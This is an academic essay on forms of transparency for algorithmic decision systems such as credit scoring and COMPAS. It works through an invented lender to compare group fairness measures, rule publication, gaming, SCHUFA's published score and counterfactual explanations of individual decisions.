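# Forms of transparency for algorithmic decision systems and which of them can meet demands for fairness

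## Algorithmic decisions, fairness demands and the meanings of transparency

An algorithmic decision system is software that scores, ranks or decides about people, together with the staff and procedures around it. Banks use such systems to approve loans, tax authorities to pick returns for audit, and immigration offices to grant or refuse visas. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) begins with a similar list of decisions, all of which people used to make themselves. The definition includes staff and procedures because software rarely settles a case alone. People choose what to predict and set the cut-off, and someone may have the power to overrule the result.

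People who worry that these systems are unfair often ask for transparency. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a count of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. It is less clear what kind of transparency the guidelines call for. Larsson and Heintz also mention a report on "algorithmic transparency" that lists seven items, of which one concerns algorithms and the other six concern data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage.

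"Fairness" is at least as ambiguous. A woman who calls her loan refusal unfair may mean that the bank made an exception to its rule for somebody else, that it refuses people of her ethnic group more often, or that it should not have considered her postcode. Publishing the bank's source code could help with one of these complaints but not the others. Whether transparency can deliver fairness therefore depends on what is disclosed and what kind of fairness is demanded.

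### Written rules and learned rules

Every algorithmic decision system uses a decision rule, which maps a person's data to a score or a decision. Staff can write the rule by hand. For example, a bank manager might decide to refuse everyone earning under €20,000, and a customer who wants to know why the threshold is €20,000 can ask the manager.

Machine learning derives the rule from past cases instead. The staff collect records of cases whose outcomes they know, pick a type of model (roughly, a formula with adjustable numbers) and a measure of error, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the numbers until the error on the records is small. The result is still a mapping from data to decisions, but nobody chose its individual numbers. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning from the algorithm that results from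 it. The training code reveals little about the resulting rule, because the same code run on different records gives a different rule. The rule can also favour one sex without a programmer writing any instruction about sex. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, describe an experimental Amazon tool for scoring job applications that favoured men because most of the past applications in its training data came from men.

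Whether a rule was learned from data does not by itself determine whether a person can understand it. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a simple method that in essence gives each input a weight and adds up the results. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO cites interpretability as a reason for this choice. Hand-written software can be harder to follow. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) describes how programmers pile up makeshift fixes that work for a while and that hardly anyone understands later.

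Learned rules also tend to change, because many firms retrain their models on new data from time to time. An applicant who submits the same form in March and June might get different answers.

### An invented lender

A made-up lender will help to keep these distinctions apart. It computes

Score = 2 × (income in units of €10,000) + 3 if the applicant has a northern postcode

and approves anyone who scores 9 or more. A northern applicant therefore needs an income of €30,000 and a southern applicant needs €45,000. Someone who earns €40,000 scores 11 in the north and gets the loan, and scores 8 in the south and does not. An underwriter could have written this formula, or a regression on past loans could have produced it, and it would read the same either way.

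Suppose a thousand people apply, 500 from each of two ethnic groups, A and B. Group membership is not an input, but 80% of group A and only 20% of group B live in the north, so 400 of the 500 northern applicants belong to group A. Someone could guess an applicant's group from the postcode alone and be right four times out of five. The postcode is a *proxy*, an input that carries information about a protected trait. The postcode bonus gives members of group A an average of 2.4 points and members of group B an average of 0.6, and the gap of 1.8 points is worth €9,000 of income.

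Leaving the protected trait out of the data therefore does not keep it out of the decisions. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls that older policy "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it as naive for this reason. The lender's formula does not show whether northerners with a given income also repay more reliably. Much of the trouble with proxies arises because an input can be both a proxy and a decent predictor.

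### Five demands for fairness

People who want fairness from this lender could want five different things, and the lender can meet some of these demands without meeting the others.

*Consistency* means applying the same rule to everyone. The lender violates it by waiving the cut-off for the manager's cousin. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, imagine a hospital that allots scarce life-saving treatment by a computerised lottery, but the person in charge bypasses the software when the head physician's son comes up. They treat consistency as only a first step towards fairness, since an employer can consistently filter out candidates by home address. Some philosophers doubt that inconsistency is much of a wrong in itself. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary decisions are of no moral concern except in special circumstances.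 They worry about many institutions using the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data, because the same person can then be arbitrarily excluded by one institution after another. If they are right, greater uniformity across lenders could make things worse.

*Group fairness* means that the system puts no group at a disadvantage. People check for it by comparing statistics, such as the approval rate or an error rate, between groups. These statistics are called group fairness measures.

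Someone could find the lender consistent and even-handed between groups and still object that where a person lives is no reason to refuse a loan. This person is demanding *legitimate grounds*, meaning defensible reasons for what the lender predicts, for the inputs it uses, and for deciding this way at all. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, distinguishes this sense of unfairness from complaints about how groups fare relative to one another. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), by Stone and Mittelstadt, argues that legitimacy comes first because it determines whether a system should have power over people, while fairness concerns only how to use that power. Debating fairness without addressing legitimacy therefore assumes that the lender should have this power.

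The refused applicant may care less about any of this than about *usable reasons*, meaning information she can use to contest a mistake or do better next time. Lipton suggests that an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if it presents clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions, and if there is some way to challenge those propositions and change the decision if they are false. She could challenge "We recorded your income as €40,000" by producing a payslip, but "You did not meet our criteria" gives her no specific claim to disprove.

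*Accountability* means that someone must answer for the system. An automated letter could give the applicant good reasons even if nobody at the lender has a duty to defend the rule. Lazar (2022) grounds this demand in a publicity requirement: reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether those with power over them exercise it legitimately. He infers that the powerful must be able to explain how they make decisions, including the computational tools they use. That explanation is for the whole community, not only the applicants the lender refused.

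### Why measures of group fairness conflict

Group fairness is the only one of the five demands that is measured numerically, and its measures give conflicting results. The results for the lender's thousand applicants follow.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 300 | 250 |
| Repayers approved | 270 | 150 |
| Non-repayers approved | 60 | 25 |
| Approval rate | 66% | 35% |
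| True positive rate (share of repayers approved) | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate (share of non-repayers approved) | 30% | 10% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 82% | 86% |

The approval rates look bad for the lender. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, an employer that selects members of a protected group at less than 80% of the most favoured group's rate has produced evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as now a general convention in fairness research. Group B's approval rate is 53% of group A's. The true positive rates look bad too, since the lender rejects 100 of the 250 reliable borrowers in group B and only 30 of the 300 in group A. But the lender can reply that 82% of the borrowers it approves in group A repay, as do 86% in group B, so an approval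 means nearly the same thing in both groups, and the approved borrowers from group B are, if anything, slightly safer.

One might hope that a better rule would equalise all four measures. In general no such rule exists, and a short identity shows why. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it for scores that predict reoffending. For the lender it reads

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

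where, within one group, *p* is the share of applicants who would repay (the base rate), TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay. The identity is only bookkeeping. Out of *N* applicants the lender approves *N* × *p* × TPR repayers. For each of these it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV non-repayers, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the approved non-repayers by the *N* × (1 − *p*) non-repayers who applied gives the false positive rate. For group A the numbers are 1.5 × (60/270) × 0.9 = 0.3, and for group B they are 1 × (25/150) × 0.6 = 0.1.

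Suppose that the lender gives both groups a true positive rate of 90% and a PPV of 82%. The last two factors are then the same for both groups, but the first is 1.5 for group A and 1 for group B, because 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. The false positive rates must therefore be 30% for group A and 20% for group B. This combination is feasible, and the lender would approve 225 repayers and 50 non-repayers from group B. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal true positive rates are compatible with equal PPV provided that the false positive rates differ. If the lender also insists on equal false positive rates, it has to approve 75 non-repayers from group B, which lowers that group's PPV to 75%.

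One narrow exception is a lender that never approves anyone who would fail to repay, which would have a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. If we also require that *refused* applicants be equally good risks in both groups, only perfect prediction meets all the requirements.

Equal approval rates can also conflict with equal error rates. A group's approval rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, so if the lender matched group A's error rates in group B, it would approve 60% of group B against 66% of group A. The gap closes only when TPR equals FPR, that is, when repayers and non-repayers have the same chance of a loan. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank where this happens. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repay their mortgages, and of 2,000 young workers, 200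 do. The bank selects 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group, which equalises the approval rates and both error rates, but choosing 30% of applicants at random would give the same rates on average.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that gives American courts a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the same share of defendants labelled high-risk reoffended in both groups. Each was right about the measure it had chosen. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of the 3,696 Black defendants and 39% of the 2,454 white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, and the other two factors in the identity equal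 across the groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants has to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers on educational and employment tests had found conflicts like this by the 1970s. The paper sorts the classical criteria into three families. For the lender, these concern how often each group gets a given score, how often the score errs in each group, and how often people with a given score repay in each group. The paper proves that when base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one satisfies any two of the three. It also proves a broader result, that two groups whose data differ can pass every item on any finite checklist of group measures and still fail some further measure. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate that gives only the verdict "fair". I would not read it as proof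 that every system wrongs somebody, because the theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences that few people would mind.

The invented example in the table hides a further difficulty. A real lender sees how its 505 approved applicants behave but not how the 495 it refused would have behaved, so it can only estimate the true and false positive rates. Approval rates can be calculated without this information, which Bargh and colleagues say is why many legal and professional frameworks rely on them. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts the value of comparing such rates at all, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Even if such comparisons are useful, calculation alone cannot determine which measure to use. Someone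 at the lender has to choose which inequality to accept, and outsiders can challenge that choice only if they know about it.

### Sources of opacity

Hayes and colleagues give three reasons why people, such as a refused applicant, cannot see how an algorithmic decision system works. The first is secrecy. Owners withhold information to protect intellectual property or to stop people from gaming the system, and sometimes people do not even know that software made a decision about them. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or a statistical model. The third is complexity. A large neural network may contain millions of interdependent numbers, and even experts who can inspect them all may be unable to say why it produced a given result.

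The lender's formula is opaque only because it is secret. If the lender published it, most applicants could work out their own scores. Publishing the millions of numbers in a neural network would end the secrecy, but the network would be just as complex as before. The right remedy therefore depends on the source of the opacity. Mann and colleagues build their taxonomy around this point and extend the list of sources to eight. Their additions include missing tools, a lack of money or computing power, and lost knowledge, as when the last programmers who understand an old COBOL system retire.

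### Four forms of transparency

Hayes and colleagues define something as transparent when relevant, understandable information about it is available to an audience and sufficient for that audience's purpose. The definition is useful mainly because anyone applying it must name the audience and the purpose. Four forms of transparency differ in these two respects.

*Rule publication* makes the source code, formula or model available to read. If the lender published its formula and cut-off, anyone could recompute a score and spot the postcode bonus. But nobody could work out the approval rates of 66% and 35% from the formula alone, because they depend on who applies.

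A *decision explanation* is an account of why one person got a particular result. One form is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the person's data that would have changed the result. For example, the southern applicant who earns €40,000 would have got the loan with an income of €45,000. Another is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the result.

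The lender could also keep its formula secret and prove that it applied the formula consistently. This would demonstrate *procedural regularity*, which the blog post *accountable algorithms* (2016) defines as decision-making under a pre-announced rule "consistently applied in all cases". The lender would first publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the rule without revealing it. For each decision, it would then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the score came from that rule and reveals nothing else. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes a protocol that combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs into logs that the public can check.

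Loi and colleagues propose *design publicity*, which discloses a system's purpose and how well the system achieves it. It has four parts: the goals and the moral constraints on them, the translation of those goals into measurable quantities, the system's performance on those measures, and proof of consistent use. The lender would have to disclose that it aims at profitable lending, that it measures this by predicted repayment, which of the conflicting fairness measures it adopted and why, and the contents of the table above. The requirement to prove consistent use overlaps with the cryptographic approach.

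An earlier classification by Lipton separates the transparency of a model, meaning some understanding of how it works, from post-hoc explanations, which convey something useful about its results without necessarily showing the mechanism. Model transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it reaches a unique solution. The lender's formula is both simulatable and decomposable. Lipton warns, however, that choosing a simple type of model does not guarantee either property, and that a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers still sort models by these three labels, but the meanings have shifted.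 *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the path from input to output is open to scrutiny, rather than for a property of the training procedure.

Creel instead classifies transparency by the level at which someone understands a computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For the lender, these would be knowledge of the formula, the program that computes it, and the processing of one application. If a clerk typed €14,000 instead of €41,000, only run transparency would expose the error. Creel's main claim is that having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having any other.

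*Transparency of What?* divides transparency into use transparency (the system's goals and uses), data transparency (the sources, processing and quality of the data), model transparency and decision transparency. Rule publication is mostly a form of model transparency, and decision explanations are mostly a form of decision transparency. Design publicity includes elements of use and data transparency and adds measured performance. The cryptographic proof does not fit well into any of these schemes, because they all classify what an outsider learns about the system. A zero-knowledge proof lets the outsider check that the lender kept to its rule without learning the rule.

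## Publishing the code or the decision rule

The simplest argument for publishing a decision rule is that people cannot object to a rule they have never seen. Citron and Pasquale (2014) apply this argument to American credit scores in *The Scored Society*. FICO and the credit bureaus disclose how much some broad categories count, but a borrower cannot find out whether using 25% of her credit limit is better or worse for her than using 15%. Citron and Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three bureaus. They take this as a sign that many scores are arbitrary. Another possibility is that the bureaus held different records on the same people, but outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because the formulas were secret.

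Secrecy can also hide bad grounds for a decision. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, took action against a credit card company over an undisclosed scoring model that penalised customers for, among other things, paying for marriage counselling with their cards. A customer who saw only her reduced credit limit could hardly have guessed why it was cut, but anyone who read the rule would have spotted the problem.

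Citron and Pasquale want safeguards modelled on due process, the legal tradition under which a government must tell people the grounds of a decision and let them contest it. Credit bureaus are private companies, so the constitutional guarantee does not bind them. Citron and Pasquale argue for a similar standard anyway, partly because a score can bring about what it predicts: a low score raises the borrower's interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Under their proposal, everyone could see all the data about themselves. FTC experts would get the data sets, the source code and the programmers' notes, and would run hypothetical applicants through the software. Ideally the public would see the scoring logic too, and a company that wanted to keep it secret would have to produce evidence that disclosure does harm. Access to the written policy alone would not be enough because,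 as *Technological Due Process* (Citron 2008) argued, programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code.

### Models short enough to read

Publishing code or a decision rule achieves little if nobody can understand it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) notes that COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, seems to be secret rather than complicated, since its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company released it. The usual remedy for complicated models is to explain them with a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the cases, and the reader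 does not know which ones. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using a model that people can understand directly.

One such model is a rule list. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced this one from the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, to predict arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
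3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule earns its place only by cutting the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to discard most of them unseen, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Rudin reports that the list has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

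A points table is another readable form, and a clerk can work out the score on paper. Rudin gives an example for arrest within three years of release, in which being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, having at least two prior arrests also adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. The total corresponds to a risk, from 11.9% at −1 point through 50% at 1 point to 95.3% at 4 points.

Short models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

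Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for records with meaningful inputs such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained far more from reading the results and correcting the data. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Her experience is wide, but it is one researcher's. For images, where neural networks have a large advantage, she says only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

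Rudin considers two possible mandates. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Either would hurt companies that charge for each prediction, since nobody would pay for a four-line list of rules that anyone can copy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum instead and releasing the model to the public.

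### What a reader of the lender's formula learns

The invented lender already has a model of the kind Rudin recommends. A reader can immediately see that a northern postcode counts as much as €15,000 of income, and that some factors, such as existing debts, play no part in the score. Such omissions can matter a great deal. COMPAS, for example, leaves out how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges who use it do not know this.

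An outsider cannot work out the approval rates of 66% and 35% from the formula alone, because they depend on who applies. An outsider who knows that most northerners belong to group A could suspect a gap but could not measure it without the applicants' records, which only the lender has. The outsider would also need repayment records to judge whether the lender can defend the postcode bonus.

### Objections to publication

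Kroll and colleagues doubt that publication establishes much, even about consistency. They point out that laypeople cannot read source code and that experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. This is a strong objection to publishing thousands of lines of code for the general public. It has less force against Citron and Pasquale's proposal, in which FTC experts would run the software as well as read it, and very little against publishing a formula with two inputs.

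Kroll and colleagues add that the source code for a learned rule reveals only the learning method. The lender can address this by publishing the trained rule, which consists of two weights and a cut-off. Publishing the trained rule does not work for a neural network. de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, concludes that developers should prefer interpretable models even if they are somewhat less accurate. This goes further than Rudin's stronger mandate, which applies only where interpretable models are no less accurate.

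A published rule may also be out of date as soon as it appears, because some systems update themselves after every decision. Firms that retrain their systems once a quarter can publish each version with its date. Citron and Pasquale similarly propose that credit bureaus run an applicant's data through old versions of their software to show how a given choice would have changed her score on three past dates. Neither remedy works for a system that updates continuously, but lenders do not have to use such a system.

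A lender could also publish one rule and use another. If the formula is simple, each applicant can recompute her own score and compare it with the decision. This would reveal that she was wrongly refused, but not that the manager's cousin received a waiver, because the cousin has no reason to complain and nobody else can see the file. Kroll and colleagues make this point about any scheme in which people check only their own cases. They propose cryptographic commitments and proofs, which can be used to check every case without disclosing the files.

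#### Gaming

Kroll and colleagues also warn that people will game a published rule. If tax cheats know which entries on a return trigger an audit, they will avoid those entries, and the tax authority will lose its warning signs. De Laat explains why this affects only some published rules. A site that ranks hotels partly on cleanliness can safely say so, because the hotels respond by cleaning their rooms. But a predictive rule relies on indicators, which people can change without changing what they indicate.

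The lender's formula contains an input of each sort. The southern applicant on €40,000 could get the loan by raising her income to €45,000, which would also make her better able to repay it, or by using a friend's northern address, which would leave her as risky as before. Kroll and colleagues concede in a footnote that people are more likely to game weak, easily altered proxies than inputs like annual income. Citron and Pasquale likewise argue that the signals in credit scoring are hard to fake, though they admit that incidental ones would lose their value. If borrowers learned that the ideal number of credit accounts is four, desperate ones would arrange to have four.

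Rudin replies to this objection that if people can game a rule, its designers probably chose the wrong inputs. This seems right for the lender. Publication would ruin the postcode bonus, which is one more reason to drop it. I would not extend the argument to tax audits, where even a well-chosen sign of evasion stops working once evaders learn to hide it.

#### Privacy, trade secrets and access for overseers

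Lenders also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Citron and Pasquale reply that the scores lenders buy would keep improving without it, because lenders want to avoid defaults anyway. They argue that a scorer's real advantage probably lies in the quantity of its data, and that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to develop better scores. These are reasonable guesses about incentives, but Citron and Pasquale offer little evidence for them beyond the lack of evidence for the opposing view.

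The privacy objection depends on what the lender publishes. The formula contains nobody's data, but applicants' records are needed to check how it treats the two groups, and the training records are needed to check whether a learned rule inherited a bias. De Laat argues that data collection, model construction and use are so closely connected that an account of one makes little sense without the others. If so, a lender that publishes only the rule leaves out information needed to understand it, and publishing the records as well would expose people's finances.

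De Laat starts by presuming that everything should be open to everyone, then tests this against four objections: privacy, gaming, competition and the difficulty of interpreting complex models. He concludes that only oversight bodies should have full access, at least for now. A regulator can examine records without publishing them, and it can study tax-audit rules without revealing them to tax cheats. But a refused loan applicant has to trust the regulator's findings, and the public cannot judge for itself whether the lender uses its power properly.

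De Laat's conclusion fits a tax authority better than it fits the invented lender. He himself observes that the four objections don't hold for simple ranking formulas, and most of them don't hold for the lender's formula either. The formula leaks no data, anyone can interpret it, and only the postcode is easy to game. The lender could publish the formula and let a regulator see the records, which is close to what Citron and Pasquale propose.

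### When a simpler rule is less fair

Short rules may also have a drawback. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, consider a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts the top ones. They measure *efficiency* by the average qualification of the accepted applicants and *equity* by the share who come from a disadvantaged group. They define a simple rule as one that sorts applicants into cells, each of which fixes some features and ignores the rest, and scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average qualification.

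Suppose the lender receives 200 new applications, 100 from each group, from people with identical incomes and postcodes. They all get the same score, and the lender has money for 100 loans. The formula ignores whether applicants have always paid their rent on time. In both groups, 90% of those who have would repay a loan, and 60% of the others would. But 80 applicants in group A have always paid on time, and only 40 in group B, perhaps because group B's pay is less regular. The table gives the average results of four ways to choose who gets a loan.

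| How the lender chooses 100 of the 200 | Approved applicants who repay | Approved applicants from group B |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery, since all scores are equal | 78% | 50% |
| By group membership, A before B | 84% | 0% |
| By rent record, punctual tenants first | 90% | 33% |
| Punctual tenants from group B first, then by lottery | 81% | 62.5% |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that some more complex rule always beats a simple one on both efficiency and equity. In this example, the rule in the last row beats the one in the first. Their second theorem is that ignoring a relevant feature can give a decision-maker a reason to discriminate. A lender that looks at rent records gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group, because punctual tenants from both groups repay equally often. If it ignores rent records, it can raise repayments from 78% to 84% by favouring group A.

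In the third row, using the rent record produces the most repayments but gives group B a smaller share of the loans than the lottery does. So the theorems do not imply that the most detailed rule is best for the disadvantaged group. In this example, the only way to improve on the lottery in both repayments and group B's share is to take group membership into account, which the law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge this, but reply that lawmakers need to know what would be lost by forbidding it.

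The proofs assume that applicants with the same full set of features are equally qualified whatever their group, and that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises with every step up in qualification. They also assume that no two different sets of applicants have the same average qualification by coincidence, which implies that every feature matters at least a little. The theorems don't establish how much. If the features that a short rule omits hardly improve predictions, as Rudin's experience suggests is common, the loss could be tiny. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also note that simplification is only one route to interpretability. A points table that gives the same total to people with different combinations of features falls outside their definition of simplification, although dropping inputs to shorten the table is the kind of step they mean.

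Some evidence suggests that the incentive is real. Several American localities barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, to help people with convictions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks then grew. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race to guess at it.

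### SCHUFA's published score

In March 2026 the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a score that people can calculate for themselves (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the country's whole adult population. The new score is the sum of points for twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. SCHUFA calls it "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks" and says that individuals and companies now see the same number.

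SCHUFA's criteria include the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card, the time at the current address, and recent enquiries about financial products. A record without payment defaults is worth up to 264 points, according to Expatica, a website for foreigners living in Germany. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not criteria, according to the consumer finance site Biallo (2026). But because SCHUFA published the criteria, people can see that some of them are proxies for age, since a 22-year-old cannot have a fifteen-year-old credit card.

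Complaints of this sort soon arrived. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, analyses cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May. A 22-year-old objected that the score treats ordinary features of being young as risks. Another person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Some felt forced to stay with an expensive bank or phone company because switching could lower their score. This is the gaming problem as experienced by the people being scored, who change their behaviour to suit the score without becoming any more likely to pay their bills. vzbv selected striking cases, so they do not show how common such experiences are.

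Other complaints suggest that the published points leave important things unexplained. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts received a score of 695 and felt wronged. Several people saw their rating drop under the new system although their finances had not changed, and some who asked why got only general information about the method. Knowing how many points an address is worth also does not help much if the date on file is wrong. Someone who wanted to correct the recorded time at his address had to pay for an official certificate, and SCHUFA did not tell him where its figure came from.

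A company may also use a different score from the published one. According to BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, SCHUFA postponed the launch because too few companies had switched. Hubrig's commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* still described the changeover as gradual in November 2026. During the transition, someone could calculate her new score correctly while her bank consulted the old one.

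Even a bank that has switched does not decide by the score alone. SCHUFA says that banks also use other data in a credit check. The twelve criteria therefore determine the score, but the bank sets its own rule for granting the loan. vzbv wants lawmakers to settle, among other questions, how people can find out what effect the score had on whether they got a loan or a phone contract.

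## Explaining individual decisions

Suppose a southern applicant who earns €35,000 asks the invented lender for a loan. She scores 7 points, needs 9, and gets a refusal letter. The lender can give her a decision explanation even if it keeps its formula secret or uses a neural network that she could not read.

### What the applicant could do with reasons

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) start from what a person affected by a decision might want, which is to understand it, contest it, or get a better result next time. For example, if a woman is told she was refused a loan because her income was too low, she knows to check her income record, where a clerk may have entered €53,000 as €35,000. If the record is right, she can find out how much more she would have to earn. Wachter and colleagues argue that none of this requires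 the lender to describe the inner workings of its software. They want organisations to explain approvals as well as refusals, and partly automated decisions as well as fully automated ones, which is more than they think European data protection law requires.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people are morally owed such reasons. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs after a secret model rated their teaching. Bax asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it was unable to explain. Vredenburgh thinks Bax and her colleagues lacked *informed self-advocacy*, her term for the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to meet them, and holding decision-makers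 to account for mistakes. People have a weighty interest in this ability when an institution they cannot realistically avoid has power over them. Vredenburgh holds that such an interest supports a right to explanations if they protect it better than the alternatives do and impose burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

Vredenburgh argues that people need more than evidence that something went wrong, even though such evidence is easier to provide. Her example is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled jobs that involved personality tests. Every employer rejected him, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people have no lawyer in the family and could do little with the word "red", because they would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it did so well.

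Vredenburgh therefore argues that decision-makers owe people two kinds of explanation, not just a list of decisive inputs. A *normative explanation* gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, and a *causal explanation* describes what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards. The southern applicant would learn why the lender thinks a northern postcode deserves three points, and what tends to make borrowers repay. Vredenburgh distinguishes these explanations from those proposed by Wachter and colleagues, which describe how the model's output depends on its inputs.

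In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge defend the right on the basis of trust. They reject the view that informed consent is a transaction completed when a person hands over her data, which they consider especially inadequate when companies later use the data for something else.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues borrow from the theory of knowledge the idea of explaining a decision by what would have changed it. Philosophers in that field ask what someone would have believed if the facts had been different. Suppose a person, S, would not believe *p* if *q* were false. Then *q* explains why S believes *p*, even if it is not a good reason. In the paper's example, S trusts someone because that person is a Capricorn.

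Finding a counterfactual is like training a model in reverse. During training, the computer keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's numbers. Here it keeps the model fixed and adjusts one person's data. Let *x* be the applicant's data, *f* the decision rule and *y*′ the output she wants. The computer looks for altered data *x*′ that minimise

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term is large if the altered data fail to produce the wanted output, and the second is large if the altered data differ a lot from the real data. The computer solves the problem for some value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to *y*′. Starting from different random points can produce several answers, which the lender could offer as alternatives. The squared term also penalises scores above *y*′, so a lender with a cut-off should penalise only scores below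 the cut-off.

For the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = sum over all inputs *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between an applicant's value for input *k* and the median value. Dividing by it puts euros and postcodes on a common scale. Adding up plain differences, rather than their squares, favours answers that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to understand.

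The southern applicant could have got the loan with an income of €45,000, which gives exactly 9 points, or with a northern address, which gives 10. If the MAD of income is €10,000, raising her income by €10,000 has a distance of 1. If the postcode is 0 for south and 1 for north, its median is 0.5, because half the applicants live in each region. Everyone is 0.5 away from that median, so the MAD is also 0.5, and moving north has a distance of 1/0.5 = 2, which makes it a larger change than the increase in income.

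But if the applicants' incomes were bunched together, with a MAD of €4,000, the same raise would have a distance of 2.5, and the lender would tell her about the northern address instead, even though her data and the decision rule were unchanged. The measure also works badly for yes-or-no inputs. If one more northerner applied, the median postcode would be 1, most applicants would be exactly at the median, and the MAD would be zero, so calculating the distance would require dividing by zero. Wachter and colleagues call their measure a sensible first choice that developers should refine for each task.

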